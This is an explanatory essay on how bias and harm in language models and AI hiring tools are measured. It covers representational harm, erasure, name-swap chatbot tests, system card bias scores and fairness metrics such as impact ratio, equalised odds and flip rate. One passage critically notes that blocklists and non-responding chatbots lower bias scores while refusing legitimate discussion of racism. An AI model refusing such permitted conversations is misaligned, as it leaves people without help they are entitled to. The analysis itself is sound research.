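Suppose a model writes 1,000 stories about women and 1,000 about men, and the judges mark 30 of the stories about women and 10 of those about men as harmful. The harm rate is 3 per cent for stories about women, 1 per cent for stories about men and 2 per cent overall.

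These figures compare the groups that the stories are about. Comparing the groups that users belong to might give very different results. A chatbot that told sexist jokes only to men would have a higher harm rate for male users, although the jokes were about women.

### Allocational and representational harm

Most taxonomies start from a distinction that researchers drew in 2017. Allocational harm is the unfair distribution of things like jobs and loans. Representational harm is depicting a social group in a demeaning or stereotyped way, or leaving it out. A model may do allocational harm if it keeps Leila off a job shortlist because of her name, and it does representational harm if it writes stories in which everyone with a name like hers is a cleaner.

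Later taxonomies divided representational harm further, but they disagreed about whether it was located in the model, in its outputs or in its effects on people. *An Empirical Study of Metrics to Measure Representational Harms in Pre-Trained Language Models* (2023) defined it as a systematic association, in the model, between marginalised groups and negative perceptions or stereotypes. By that definition, a model could contain the harm before anyone used it. Other researchers looked for the harm in outputs. In 2024, Chien and Danks instead listed effects on people, such as stress and changes in how they feel about their identity.

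*Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (Corvi, Washington and colleagues, 2025) applies the philosopher J. L. Austin's theory of speech acts to representational harms. When someone asks "Can you pass the salt?", the theory distinguishes the words, the act of making a request, and the effect, which is that somebody passes the salt. The paper treats stereotyping, demeaning and erasing as acts that a system's output performs. Their harmful effect is to entrench a social hierarchy that gives some groups more power, status or opportunity than others.

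They define the three acts as follows:

- *Stereotyping* presents the members of a group as alike and as different from other people, and treats some trait as a sign of truly belonging to the group. The trait can be flattering.
- *Demeaning* disempowers a group by stressing how it differs from others, without treating any trait as a sign of truly belonging.
- *Erasing* disempowers a group by ignoring differences that matter socially, as when someone denies that bisexuality exists.

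One earlier taxonomy included making people less able to take part in public life. Corvi and colleagues point out that this is an effect rather than an act, so nobody can measure it by reading outputs. Researchers would probably have to study how people behave over time.

### What counts as erasure

Erasure is especially hard to count because the tester is looking for something that isn't there. Every text leaves out nearly everything, so omission alone can't be enough to count as erasure. Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026) propose a definition with six components in *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP*, and they think a tester has to specify all six before measuring anything. Roughly, erasure occurs when a text or other output that should reflect certain knowledge gives something less emphasis than an alternative would, and that alternative would do less to reproduce some undesirable social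 or historical pattern.

The main example is a system that summarises a news article about a man police officers shot. The summary says he "died in an officer-involved shooting".

| Component | What the tester must specify | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Who or what the output may erase | The officers' role in the shooting |
| Object of analysis | Where to look for the erasure | The summary |
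| Background conditions | The pattern that the output should not reproduce | News media playing down police violence |
| Base knowledge | What the output should reflect | The original article |
| Alternative | An output that reproduces the pattern less | "police officers shot and killed him" |
| De-emphasis | How the output differs from the alternative | Its wording hides who fired |

Comparing an output with the base knowledge prevents some unfair accusations of erasure. If an article never mentions anybody's nationality, a summary that also leaves it out has not erased it. But the alternative output we compare it with need not be one the system could produce. A program that can only label people male or female may still erase other identities, because we can imagine a better set of labels.

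Liu and colleagues used the definition to examine nine papers on erasure in language technology. The papers rarely said what a better output would look like. One of them estimated how likely a model was to complete "I am from" with the name of each country, and compared this with where the world's English speakers live. Liu and colleagues find it unclear why the two should match. Comparing the model's answers with where its users come from might show that it erases different countries.

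The definition requires a judgment that some pattern ought not to continue, which is closer to what Schulz and colleagues mean by injustice. It doesn't require that anyone be worse off, or that a social group be treated worse. In the example, the summary obscures what the police did, and the complaint would be much the same whoever the dead man was. So even a perfect count of erasures would not measure how many people were harmed or how many acts of discrimination occurred. Some erasures would be both harmful and discriminatory, such as a careers chatbot's failure ever to mention disabled people's right to adjustments at work.

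### How a user's name changes a chatbot's answers

OpenAI's *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024), one of the largest evaluations of this kind, tested whether ChatGPT answers people differently depending on their names. ChatGPT can store a user's name from earlier chats, and at the time it had access to the name in about 15 per cent of chats.

The researchers took about 1.1 million opening messages from real conversations and sorted them into 66 tasks, such as writing a story or a cover letter. Six models answered the messages, and the researchers changed only the stored name, using names typical of women or men and of Asian, Black, Hispanic or white Americans. One of the six, GPT-4o, then served as the judge and compared pairs of answers. For gender, it had to choose one of three verdicts:

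- Giving the first answer to a woman and the second to a man would be a harmful stereotype.
- Giving the second answer to a woman and the first to a man would be a harmful stereotype.
- Neither would be.

The researchers gave the judge the answers without labels showing who had received each one. When they had included the labels, the judge classified nearly every difference as a harmful stereotype, and often did so again after they swapped the labels. Removing the labels reduced this problem.

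Chance can also produce what looks like a stereotype. Suppose users ask for simple "ECE" projects, and the chatbot sometimes takes this to mean education and sometimes engineering. If it tosses a fair coin for everyone, a quarter of the pairs will have a woman with an education answer and a man with an engineering one, and another quarter will have the reverse. Eloundou and colleagues therefore subtract the reverse rate *R* from the forward rate *F*:

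H = F − R

With the coin, H = 0.25 − 0.25 = 0. Now suppose women get the education answer 70 per cent of the time and men 40 per cent. If the judge counts every mismatched pair, *F* is 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42, *R* is 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12, and H is 0.30. In a simple case like this, H is the difference between 70 and 40 per cent.

H is closer to a measure of discrimination in the descriptive sense than to a measure of harmful stereotypes, which is what Eloundou and colleagues call it. It is a version of the but-for test, since only the name changes, so a chatbot that gave everyone the same sexist answer would score zero.

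On a random sample of English chats, H for gender was below 0.1 per cent for every model. It was highest for open-ended tasks, especially writing stories, where the oldest model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, scored over 2 per cent. The other five models stayed below 1 per cent on every task. The researchers found no significant differences in the quality of answers. They also tested four models before reinforcement learning, a late stage of training that rewards preferred answers, and found biases roughly 3 to 12 times larger.

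To check the judge, the researchers had both GPT-4o and a group of people rate another set of pairs. They took the opening messages for these pairs from two public collections of chats to protect users' privacy. The correlation between GPT-4o's ratings and the human average was 0.86 for gender, 0.75 for comparisons of Asian with white names, 0.67 for Black with white and only 0.34 for Hispanic with white, where 1 would mean that the two rose and fell exactly in line and 0 would mean no relation. The low rates for gender are therefore more trustworthy than those for race.

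The rates also depended on details of the set-up. They were about twice as high when the name came from ChatGPT's memory as when it came from a profile the user had written. In one example, changing "5" to "some" in a request removed the difference between the responses to two names. OpenAI has since replaced all six models, so the rates are mostly of historical interest, but a tester could use the same method on any chatbot that has access to its users' names.

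### What recent system cards report

Developers publish a system card for most major models, describing how they tested each one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of the same model, includes results on BBQ, a benchmark of questions about invented people. In one question, a 78-year-old and a 22-year-old organise a book club, and the model has to say who was forgetful. The ambiguous version contains no evidence of who was, so the right answer is "unknown". The other version adds that the 22-year-old couldn't remember some members' names.

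Mythos 5.1 answered 100 per cent of the ambiguous questions correctly and 89.9 per cent of the others. Its bias scores were 0.03 and −0.91 per cent respectively, where zero means that its errors lean neither towards stereotypes nor away from them. The second score was negative because, when the right answer confirmed a stereotype, the model was slightly more likely to say it couldn't tell.

The book club doesn't exist, so no answer about it harms anyone. BBQ measures whether a model falls back on stereotypes when it lacks evidence, which may help predict how it treats real people. But the ambiguous questions, which make up half the test, are of little use for comparing the best models once a model has scored perfectly on them.

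The same card describes a test of political even-handedness with 1,350 pairs of prompts that take opposing sides. A Claude model grades whether the two answers in each pair are similar in depth and quality, which it can do without deciding whether anything is harmful. Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3 per cent.

OpenAI's cards include both kinds of test. The chapter on bias in the GPT-5.6 card consists of a single test, which OpenAI calls the First-Person Fairness Evaluation, using the same term as the study of names. Many of the other safety scores measure rule-breaking. OpenAI explains that the main one in that card checks whether an output is of a kind that the company's policies forbid. The company's own rules therefore serve as the taxonomy, and an answer that breaks none of them can't affect the score, however badly it treats someone.

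OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports how often the model responds safely to prompts that the company chose because its existing models handled them badly. OpenAI warns that the error rates don't represent average use. A failure rate of 10 per cent on these prompts doesn't mean that one user in ten gets a harmful answer.

### Whether a representational harm is a harm

It isn't obvious whether representational harms are harms, in the sense of setbacks to someone's well-being, or wrongs that researchers call harms.

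Chien and Danks's list of effects fits the first reading. People who read insulting descriptions of their own group may feel worse, and others who read them may treat the group worse. On that reading, a stereotyped output is only a possible cause of harm. To find out whether it did any, we need to know who read it, how it affected them, and what they would have read otherwise. An output that nobody reads does no harm, but it adds as much to the count as one in a company's advertisement that may harm thousands. If a user would have found the same stereotype with a search engine, the chatbot may have made no difference.

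Blodgett and colleagues seem closer to the second reading, since they want researchers to treat demeaning depictions as harmful in themselves. A tester then needs no evidence that anyone was made worse off, but she does need to know the context in which the text was produced. A novelist might have asked for a racist speech, or a company's chatbot might have given it to customers who asked about the weather. What the company knew also matters, because knowingly leaving a fault that affects one answer in 10,000 may be worse than being surprised by a fault that affects one in 100. So on this reading too, a higher harm rate doesn't always mean a greater wrong.

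Counting every affront to dignity as a setback to well-being would make the two readings agree, but the objection to widening "harm" in that way applies here too.

Corvi and colleagues seem to offer a third option, that the harm consists in entrenching a hierarchy. They say this happens when a system generates the output, and that effects on people's beliefs and feelings may come later. This is hard to accept as a causal claim, because a stereotype that a tester generates in a laboratory and deletes unread does not seem to entrench anything. They might mean instead that such outputs partly constitute the hierarchy, much as Cullity and Wodak say that discriminatory acts partly constitute a group's lower standing. That is more plausible for outputs that people see. But this claim is about a group's position in society, so we would still need to ask whether any particular person is worse off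 or has a complaint.

The second reading seems to fit most of these evaluations better, because the testers collect texts and judgments about them. This makes "harm rate" a misleading name. Someone who hears that a chatbot has a harm rate of 0.1 per cent will probably think that it hurts one user in a thousand, even though the tester may not have studied any users.

### Worse treatment in polite words

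In an example from Eloundou and colleagues, Mary and John ask a chatbot for career advice, and it suggests nursing to Mary and medicine to John. Both answers may be friendly and sensible, so a judge who reads them one at a time will find nothing harmful in either and miss the problem, which shows only when we compare them.

Other differences are too small to see in any single pair. Eloundou and colleagues had GPT-4o look for these across 100,000 prompts. It judged the answer to the woman to be in simpler language in 52.1 per cent of pairs, where 50 would mean no difference. It was slightly more likely to pick the answer to the man as the one with extra context. Its ratings for simple language had a correlation of only 0.48 with people's ratings, so these results are suggestive at best. Even a real difference would be discrimination only if simpler answers were a disadvantage, and some users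 may prefer them.

A harm rate can also count acceptable outputs. In April 2026, OpenAI investigated GPT-5.5's score of 0.868 on hateful content and traced it to requests to translate text that contained such content. Translating the text did not break the company's rules. A person who asks for a translation of a threatening letter needs to know what it says, and a softened version could put them in danger.

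A month later, in the card for GPT-5.5 Instant, OpenAI merged its tests for hate and harassment because they overlapped. The combined score measures discrimination less well than a separate score for hate would, because people can harass a former partner or a neighbour without caring what group that person belongs to. Merging the tests may still be sensible for a company that wants to prevent both hate and harassment.

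Two hypothetical models illustrate both problems. One insults 2 per cent of its users at random. The other never insults anyone, but writes weaker cover letters for people with minority names. Their harm rates are 2 per cent and zero, yet only the second model discriminates. Reporting the rates by group would show that the first model insults every group equally often, but it would miss the second model's discrimination, because that model's harm rate is zero for every group.

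Trying to lower a harm rate can make matters worse. Eloundou and colleagues note that a chatbot that never responds has no name bias. A more realistic case is the lists of forbidden words that some developers use to prevent offensive output. Liu and colleagues cite research which found that such lists can also block discussion of race. The system then produces fewer insults, but someone who wants to talk about the racism they face gets no answer.

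### From a benchmark score to harm in the world

Suppose we settle on the first reading and want to know how much a system sets people back. A rough estimate would be

expected harm = N × q × a × d

where *N* is the number of outputs in actual use, *q* is the share that are bad, *a* is the share of those that affect somebody, and *d* is the average setback to the people affected. A benchmark estimates *q*, and only if its prompts resemble actual use.

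Neither the rate nor the number of bad outputs is enough to show which of two systems does more harm, because some bad outputs are much more harmful than others. A chatbot might produce a billion answers, of which 0.1 per cent are bad, while a screening program makes 10,000 decisions, of which 5 per cent are bad. The chatbot then produces a million bad answers and the program makes 500 bad decisions. The program may still do more harm if most of the bad answers are jokes that people soon forget and many of the bad decisions keep somebody from getting a job.

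Even *q* is difficult to estimate. Harvey, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms Caused by LLM-Based Systems*, interviewed 12 people whose job was to test such systems. All of them had rejected some public tests because they doubted that the tests measured what they were supposed to, or because the tests didn't suit their system. Several had found no public test they could use. One found that many samples in a dataset for measuring gender bias in hate speech detectors merely contained words about gender. Another needed to test how a system behaved in the workplace, where people write differently than they do in casual chats. Half of the 12 worried that the questions in public benchmarks may have been in a model's training data.

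Participants who did get a score were sometimes unsure how to interpret it. One asked, "when will this number become problematic?" Some also gave low priority to measuring harms they had no clear way to fix. This partly supports Schulz and colleagues' complaint about engineers, since problems without a technical solution may go unmeasured. Harvey and colleagues warn that their participants were probably not typical, so the interviews show difficulties that testers can face, but not how common those difficulties are.

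The study of names estimates *q* better than most benchmarks do because it uses real requests. But it covers only the first message of each chat, and it can't detect bias that depends on how people write rather than on their names. Eloundou and colleagues also say that they can't determine the real-world effects of these differences, and they didn't follow users to see, for example, whether Mary became a nurse.

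Companies that build products on a model may be better placed to find out. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) argues that suppliers of general-purpose models have limited insight into how their choices affect fairness later on, whereas companies that deploy the models are closer to the users. A company with a careers chatbot, for example, could withhold names from the model for a random half of consenting users and compare which courses the two groups apply for. If women whose names the model received applied for less ambitious courses than women whose names were withheld, that would be evidence of an effect on people's lives, but not yet of harm, since some of them may be happier as a result. The comparison would also measure only an average effect, so it couldn't show whether Mary herself would have chosen differently.

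## Fairness metrics and what they say about harm

Most fairness metrics are averages too. They describe a system's decisions about whole groups and usually leave out what happens to people afterwards. A metric can therefore improve while more people are harmed. We can see how by calculating several metrics and counting the harms for the same employer.

Suppose the employer is opening a warehouse and hires everyone its language model shortlists. A hundred people from group A apply and a hundred from group B, and their names show which group they belong to. Fifty people in each group can do the job well. The employer tries three versions of the model, none of which shortlists anyone who can't do the job:

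- *System 1* shortlists 40 people from A and 20 from B. Another 20 people from B would make the list if they had A names.
- *System 2* gives every application the harsh reading that System 1 gives to those with B names. It shortlists 20 people from A and the same 20 from B as before.
- *System 3* shortlists 40 people from each group. But ten people from B miss out because of their names, and ten others from B get in because of theirs.

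For now, assume that nobody who misses out finds an equally good job.

### The selection-rate gap and the impact ratio

Let s(A) and s(B) be the shares of each group that a system selects. Two common metrics compare them by subtraction and by division:

selection-rate gap = s(A) − s(B)

impact ratio = s(B) / s(A)

For System 1, the gap is 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2, or 20 percentage points, and the impact ratio is 0.2 / 0.4 = 0.5. Systems 2 and 3 both have a gap of zero and a ratio of 1, which computer scientists call demographic parity.

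Under the four-fifths rule in the US Code of Federal Regulations (2024), enforcement agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is below 80 per cent of the highest group's rate. Raghavan and Kim (2026) give the example of a benefit that goes to 67 per cent of Black applicants and 90 per cent of white applicants. The ratio is 74 per cent, so the practice fails the test. The ratio can also make a difference look small or large depending on whether we count the people who receive the benefit or those who are turned down. In the same example, Black applicants are more than three times as likely to be turned down, at 33 per cent against 10 per cent.

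Computer scientists often treat the 0.8 threshold for the ratio between two groups' selection rates as the law itself. *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (2025) points out that the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission has called it "merely a rule of thumb". The rule makes no allowance for sampling error, so with few applicants, chance alone can push a ratio below 0.8. *AgentFairBench* (2026) found one ratio below the threshold among 34 comparisons of how AI agents treat invented people. A model selected 50 per cent of the profiles with names typical of white men and 64.6 per cent of those with names typical of Black women, but there were only 24 profiles, so the result may be due to chance.

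Pooling jobs can hide a low ratio. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) argues that when one company's algorithm screens applicants for many employers, we should calculate the ratio for each position separately. For example, a firm might hire 16 of 20 applicants from group A and 48 of 80 from group B as drivers. It might also hire 32 of 80 applicants from A and 4 of 20 from B as clerks. B's hiring rate is 0.75 times A's for drivers and 0.5 times A's for clerks, so the firm fails the test for both jobs. Yet of the 100 applicants from each group, it hires 48 from A and 52 from B, because most applicants from B applied to be drivers, and that job was easier to get.

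The gap and the ratio come closest to measuring indirect discrimination, since they compare results regardless of how the results came about. But they don't measure it exactly. Thomsen's lottery, in which all the women happened to lose their jobs, has an impact ratio of zero, though nobody discriminated against them. The metrics also don't show whether an employer had a good reason for a rule that excludes more people from one group.

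### Equalised odds and predictive values

Equalised odds takes one possible reason into account by comparing people who are equally qualified. It has two conditions:

Pr(selected | qualified, A) = Pr(selected | qualified, B)

Pr(selected | unqualified, A) = Pr(selected | unqualified, B)

The upper line gives the true positive rate, and the lower line gives the false positive rate. System 1 selects 40 of the 50 qualified people in A and 20 of the 50 in B, so its true positive rates are 0.8 and 0.4. Because these differ, it fails. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) uses a simpler metric, the equal opportunity difference: the true positive rate of the disadvantaged group minus that of the privileged group. For System 1 it is −0.4.

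Systems 2 and 3 satisfy equalised odds. System 3 does so only because the ten people who gain from their names are as able as the ten who lose. If the ten who gain couldn't do the job, the true positive rate for B would drop to 0.6, the false positive rate would rise to 0.2, and System 3 would no longer satisfy equalised odds.

Equalised odds comes closest to testing for indirect discrimination that the employer can't justify by people's qualifications. Its main practical weakness is that it requires knowing who is qualified. An employer never finds out how well the people it rejected would have done the job, and if it relies on managers' ratings of past employees, the managers' prejudices affect the test.

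Hinsch (2026), in *Framing Computational Fairness and Non-Discrimination*, objects to the metric itself. He thinks a procedure is fair between groups if its predictions are equally reliable for each of them. On his view, we should therefore ask what share of the people a system rejects were rejected wrongly. For System 1, that share is 10 of 60 in A (17 per cent) and 30 of 80 in B (37.5 per cent). System 1 therefore fails Hinsch's test as well as equalised odds.

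Equalised odds and predictive parity conflict when the groups have different proportions of qualified members. Suppose A and B have 100 people each, and 50 people in A but only 20 in B can do the job. A model that selects 80 per cent of the qualified people and 10 per cent of the unqualified people in each group satisfies equalised odds. It selects 40 qualified and 5 unqualified people from A, and 16 qualified and 8 unqualified people from B. This violates predictive parity, because 89 per cent of those selected from A can do the job, compared with 67 per cent from B. Researchers have proved that in realistic conditions no system can meet both standards when the groups differ in this way.

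Hinsch concludes that equalised odds isn't a requirement of fair procedure. An employer doesn't know who is qualified when it decides, so it can't use that information to estimate the risk of error. He considers an airline passenger who knows he isn't carrying a bomb and asks how often security flags innocent people like him. Hinsch replies that security staff can't always be required to act on what passengers know about themselves. That seems right about whom to search, but it is less convincing as an answer to the passenger's complaint if staff search innocent people from his group far more often than other innocent people.

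Hinsch's test also allows an employer to count a woman's sex against her, as long as sex helps predict the outcome and the predictions are equally reliable for both sexes. Such an employer would still discriminate directly, in the descriptive sense. Hinsch separately requires that the burdens on people not be disproportionate, which might rule out this practice.

### The flip rate

The flip rate is the share of decisions that change when a tester changes only the sign of group membership. Let L be the number of people from B who lose the job because of their names, G the number who gain it because of their names, and n the number who apply. Then

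flip rate for B = (L + G) / n

System 1 has a flip rate of 20 / 100, or 20 per cent. System 3 has the same flip rate, (10 + 10) / 100, but the gap does not reflect it because the gains and losses cancel out. System 2 has a flip rate of zero because it treats every application in the same harsh way.

*HALF* (2025) defines the flip rate differently, comparing each decision with the decision on a neutral version of the same application. In either form, the flip rate comes closest to direct discrimination on the causal reading of "because", since it applies the but-for test to many applications. Hu's question about what else may change along with the name therefore applies to it too.

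Chance can also change a decision. To find out how often, *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), a test of how language models prioritise emergency patients, submitted each of 500 patient descriptions twice, unchanged. In *When Names Change Verdicts* (2026), which tested 11 models, changing demographic details flipped 2.2 per cent of decisions on average, less than the 5 per cent that the study treated as noise. This is evidence against a large effect, but it doesn't show that names had no effect. If a model read a million job applications, a real effect of 1 per cent would deny many people a job.

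*Bias in the Tails* (2026) found something like System 3 in practice. Language models summarised the same CVs under eight different names, and other models scored the summaries. If *k* of the eight versions pass, the share of pairs that get different decisions is

k(8 − k) / 28

When four versions pass, this is 16 / 28, or 57 per cent. The typical change in score was close to zero, so reporting only that would have missed the summaries that changed enough to flip decisions. Since a model may word a summary differently each time, the names may not have caused all of these flips.

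A low flip rate doesn't prove fairness either, as *Belief-Sim* (2026) warns, because a model can infer group membership from other details. A model that marks down everyone with a career gap may reject far more women than men and still have a flip rate of zero when names are swapped.

### Counting the people who lose out

In a last variant of System 1, everyone it rejects immediately gets an equally good job elsewhere. The table compares all four cases.

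| | System 1 | System 2 | System 3 | System 1, with equally good jobs elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected from A and B | 40 and 20 | 20 and 20 | 40 and 40 | 40 and 20 |
| Selection-rate gap | 20 points | 0 | 0 | 20 points |
| Impact ratio | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| True positive rates for A and B | 0.8 and 0.4 | 0.4 and 0.4 | 0.8 and 0.8 | 0.8 and 0.4 |
| Flip rate for B | 20% | 0% | 20% | 20% |
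| Who is worse off overall | 20 people from B, compared with having A names | 20 people from A, compared with System 1 | 10 people from B, compared with having A names | Nobody |

None of the metrics measures how many people are worse off. System 2 has perfect scores, although 20 people lose jobs they would have had under System 1. The two versions of System 1 have identical scores, but one leaves 20 people without work because of their names and the other leaves nobody worse off.

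The harm count also has a weakness, since it depends on the baseline. Suppose human recruiters used to do the screening and would have hired only 15 people from B, all of them among the 20 that System 1 selects. Compared with the recruiters, System 1 harms nobody in B and helps five people. The employer could truthfully announce this, even though 20 people from B still miss out because of their names. The flip rate is the same with either baseline because its comparison is built in.

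People who disagree about Helen at Cambridge will disagree about the last column too. Hinsch thinks the specific wrong of discrimination comes from the combined effects of many unfair decisions. If only a few employers are biased and a woman they reject can easily find work elsewhere, he thinks those employers may disrespect her but don't impose the burdens that make discrimination wrong. On his view, a flip rate of 20 per cent at one employer matters much less than the same rate at every employer in town.

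It also matters whether the number of jobs is fixed. If the warehouse has 60 jobs, 140 applicants will be rejected whatever the model does, and removing its bias only changes which ones. Thomsen calls this the musical chairs objection to his harm-based account, because the bias seems to redistribute harm without adding to it. He replies that the same rejection usually hurts members of vulnerable groups more, and that people who learn of the unequal treatment may feel humiliated or come to look down on the group.

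This works only if applicants from B are poorer or the bias becomes known. Still, the objection concerns total harm. Someone from B who lost a job because of her name is worse off than she would have been with another name, even if someone from A gains as much.

### Levelling down

Replacing System 1 with System 2 closes the gap by taking jobs away from 20 people in A, without giving anyone in B a job. This is levelling down, which hardly seems an improvement in any respect. Derek Parfit made it famous as an objection to strict equality.

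Someone who thinks discrimination can be wrong without harm could reply that System 2 may be an improvement in one respect, since people from B no longer get a harsher reading because of their names. On the harm-based account it is hard to see any improvement, unless the old bias also caused humiliation. But neither side has to recommend System 2, because the employer could give everyone the reading that A names used to get. The discrimination would then be gone, and the employer would hire 40 people from each group.

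Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, explain why developers often level down without meaning to. Demographic parity requires only that the groups' selection rates match, so a system can satisfy it by selecting everyone, no one or any share in between. Developers then look for the most accurate system that satisfies it. They lose the least accuracy by changing the decisions the system was least sure of, and both groups have such decisions, so the most accurate solution is usually to raise the worse-off group's selection rate a little and lower the better-off group's a little.

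Their example is a program that predicts lung cancer and misses more future cases among Black patients than among white ones. Its developers can reclassify uncertain Black patients from low to high risk, which catches more cancers but also causes more false alarms. If a gap remains when the false alarms become too many, the developers can still close it by reclassifying some white patients from high to low risk, but this misses more cancers without helping any Black patients.

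When Mittelstadt and colleagues ran standard examples from two popular fairness toolkits, parity was achieved partly by making results worse for the better-off group. Researchers tend to publish only the difference between groups, so readers can't tell whether one group's results improved or the other's got worse. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept that such metrics can be useful as warnings, but think they make bad targets. They would instead require a minimum rate for every group. If the employer had to select at least 70 per cent of the qualified people in each group, System 2 would fail because it selects only 40 per cent of them.

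Thomsen uses similar cases to argue that there is no moral reason to pursue parity for its own sake. Suppose tumours are malignant in half of the patients from one group and a fifth of those from another. A perfect test then has a gap of 30 percentage points in positive results, and the only way to close it is to give some patients wrong diagnoses. Or if a test is right for 99 per cent of majority patients and 95 per cent of minority patients, and nobody can improve the lower figure, making the test worse for the majority would equalise accuracy but benefit nobody. These cases show that a gap isn't always bad, but they don't settle whether a gap in hiring is good evidence that something has gone wrong.

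#### Meta's advertisements

There is some evidence from a real system that levelling down can happen in practice. In 2022, Meta settled a US Department of Justice case over discrimination in how it showed housing advertisements, and agreed to bring the mix of people who see each advertisement, by sex and estimated race, closer to the mix of people eligible to see it. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, point out that under the settlement, this mix is measured by how often Meta shows an advertisement, not by how many people see it. Showing an advertisement once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman would count as perfectly equal.

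They bought 36 pairs of advertisements, identical except that Meta's correction applied to only one of each pair. In all 18 comparisons by race, the correction brought the imbalance from above 10 per cent to below it. But the corrected advertisements reached 9.82 per cent fewer people on average for the same budget. Six of the tests used an advertisement for a hair product that Meta tends to show to Black women, and in four of them both of the groups compared saw it less with the correction. Missing an advertisement for a hair product hardly harms anyone, but people might be harmed if they missed one for an affordable flat.

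Imana and colleagues avoided levelling down by splitting the budget between groups, which reached more people in every group than Meta's method did. In a simulation in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), an advertising platform achieved parity by showing men fewer advertisements and women no more than before. It stopped levelling down when it also had to keep the total number of advertisements constant. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (2026) finds that giving more weight to equality between groups can lower the better-off group's acceptance rate, whereas a "Rawlsian" metric, named for the philosopher John Rawls's concern for the worst off, never lowers any group's rate in its model.

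### Formal measures of harm

Some researchers have tried to measure harm directly. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turn the counterfactual comparative account into a formula. They compare what an agent did with a default action, such as giving a patient a placebo:

expected harm = E[max(0, U(default) − U(actual))]

U is the person's well-being, and E is the average over all possible outcomes. Taking the maximum makes the formula count only losses. A matching formula for benefit counts only gains, and expected benefit minus expected harm equals the change in expected well-being.

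They illustrate this with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60 per cent of patients and does nothing for the other 40 per cent, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80 per cent and kills the other 20 per cent. So 80 per cent of patients survive under either treatment, but half of the patients Treatment 2 kills would have recovered without it.

| | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
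|---|---|---|
| Survival | 80% | 80% |
| Expected benefit | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Expected harm | 0 | 0.1 |
| Benefit minus harm | 0.3 | 0.3 |

System 3 resembles Treatment 2, because its average result looks fine but some people lose out. Suppose the default is to read each application from B as if it had an A name, and a job is worth 1 and no job 0. The expected harm to an applicant from B is L / n, and the expected benefit is G / n. The flip rate is the sum of the two. If the groups would do equally well under the same names, as they do in this example, the selection-rate gap is the harm minus the benefit. The harm is then half the sum of the flip rate and the gap, which for System 3 is (0.2 + 0) / 2 = 0.1.

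This calculation is easier for software than for medicine. Nobody can observe the same patient both with and without a treatment, so Richens and colleagues need a causal model to fill in the missing outcome. A tester can give a language model the same application under two names and see both decisions. But she can't see how the applicant's life would have gone after the other decision, so she can't use this test to tell System 1 from its harmless variant.

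The formula also doesn't specify the default. If the default is the earlier human screening, System 1's expected harm to applicants from B is zero. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) uses this kind of default in a method for keeping a system's average harm below a chosen limit. It counts a system as harming someone only if a human expert would have got the answer right without it. Applied to hiring, that standard would not count rejecting Leila for her name as harm if a prejudiced recruiter would have rejected her too.

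#### Causes and default levels

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, replace the default action with a default level of well-being. Put informally, an event harms someone if it meets two conditions:

1. The outcome leaves her below the default level.
2. The event, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

The event *strictly* harms her if, in addition, the alternative would not have led to something even worse. Beckers and colleagues let us hold some other facts fixed as they actually were when we decide what caused what. In one of their examples, Batman dies of a heart attack a moment before a cannonball would have killed him. The ordinary counterfactual account implies that the heart attack did him no harm. But if we hold fixed the fact that the cannonball didn't kill him, he would have lived without the heart attack.

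The same move seems to work for the Jewish lecturer whom discrimination drove to America. If we hold fixed the fact that he escaped the persecution, then in the simplest version of his case his well-being without the discrimination would have been 90, compared with 80 in America. With a default level of 90, the head of the university harmed him but didn't strictly harm him, because staying would really have been worse. That is close to what many people would want to say. In the version where the German career was duller than the American one, the default level is 70, so there is still no harm.

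The definition is less helpful in Elliot's case, since either of the two rejections was enough to keep Elliot from getting the job. If we hold one fixed, removing the other changes nothing, so the prejudiced rejection is again only part of the cause.

Whether System 1 harms anyone depends on the default level. Beckers and colleagues imagine that Batman considers giving Robin golf clubs but decides to keep them. They don't count this as a harm, because Robin had no reason to expect the clubs. But they think Batman does harm a waiter in the United States if he leaves no tip, because waiters there rely on tips. If a job is more like the golf clubs, and applicants have no reason to expect it, System 1 harms nobody. If it is more like the tip, and the default for a qualified applicant is to get the job that an A name would have got her, System 1 harms 20 people.

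Beckers and colleagues see this flexibility as an advantage because it shows exactly where people disagree. That is useful in a dispute between an employer and an applicant. But a default based on what applicants are owed is circular in the same way as the fair-wage baseline for the data labellers.

### When different treatment is right

A flip rate of zero isn't always desirable. If a shop bans headwear, US law may require it to make an exception for an applicant's hijab but not for a baseball cap. A synagogue may restrict its search for a director to Jews. A model that gave the same answer about every group would get these cases wrong.

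*Fairness through Difference Awareness* (2025) reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that 32 of them assume that a fair model ignores group differences. Wang, Phan and colleagues built eight new sets of 2,000 questions each. The right answer distinguishes between groups for half the questions in each set, but not for the other half. Some sets test facts, such as which religious groups have a stronger case for asylum. Others test values, such as whether assuming that a man failed to understand a discussion is worse if he is in a wheelchair than if he has a briefcase.

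They use two metrics. *DiffAware* is the share of questions calling for a distinction on which the model picks the right group. *CtxtAware* checks that the model doesn't make distinctions everywhere:

CtxtAware = A / (A + W)

A is the number of correct distinctions, and W is the number of times the model distinguishes between groups when it should treat them alike. If a model makes 600 correct distinctions on 1,000 questions that call for one, and 200 unwarranted distinctions on 1,000 questions that don't, its DiffAware score is 600 / 1,000, or 0.6, and its CtxtAware score is 600 / (600 + 200), or 0.75.

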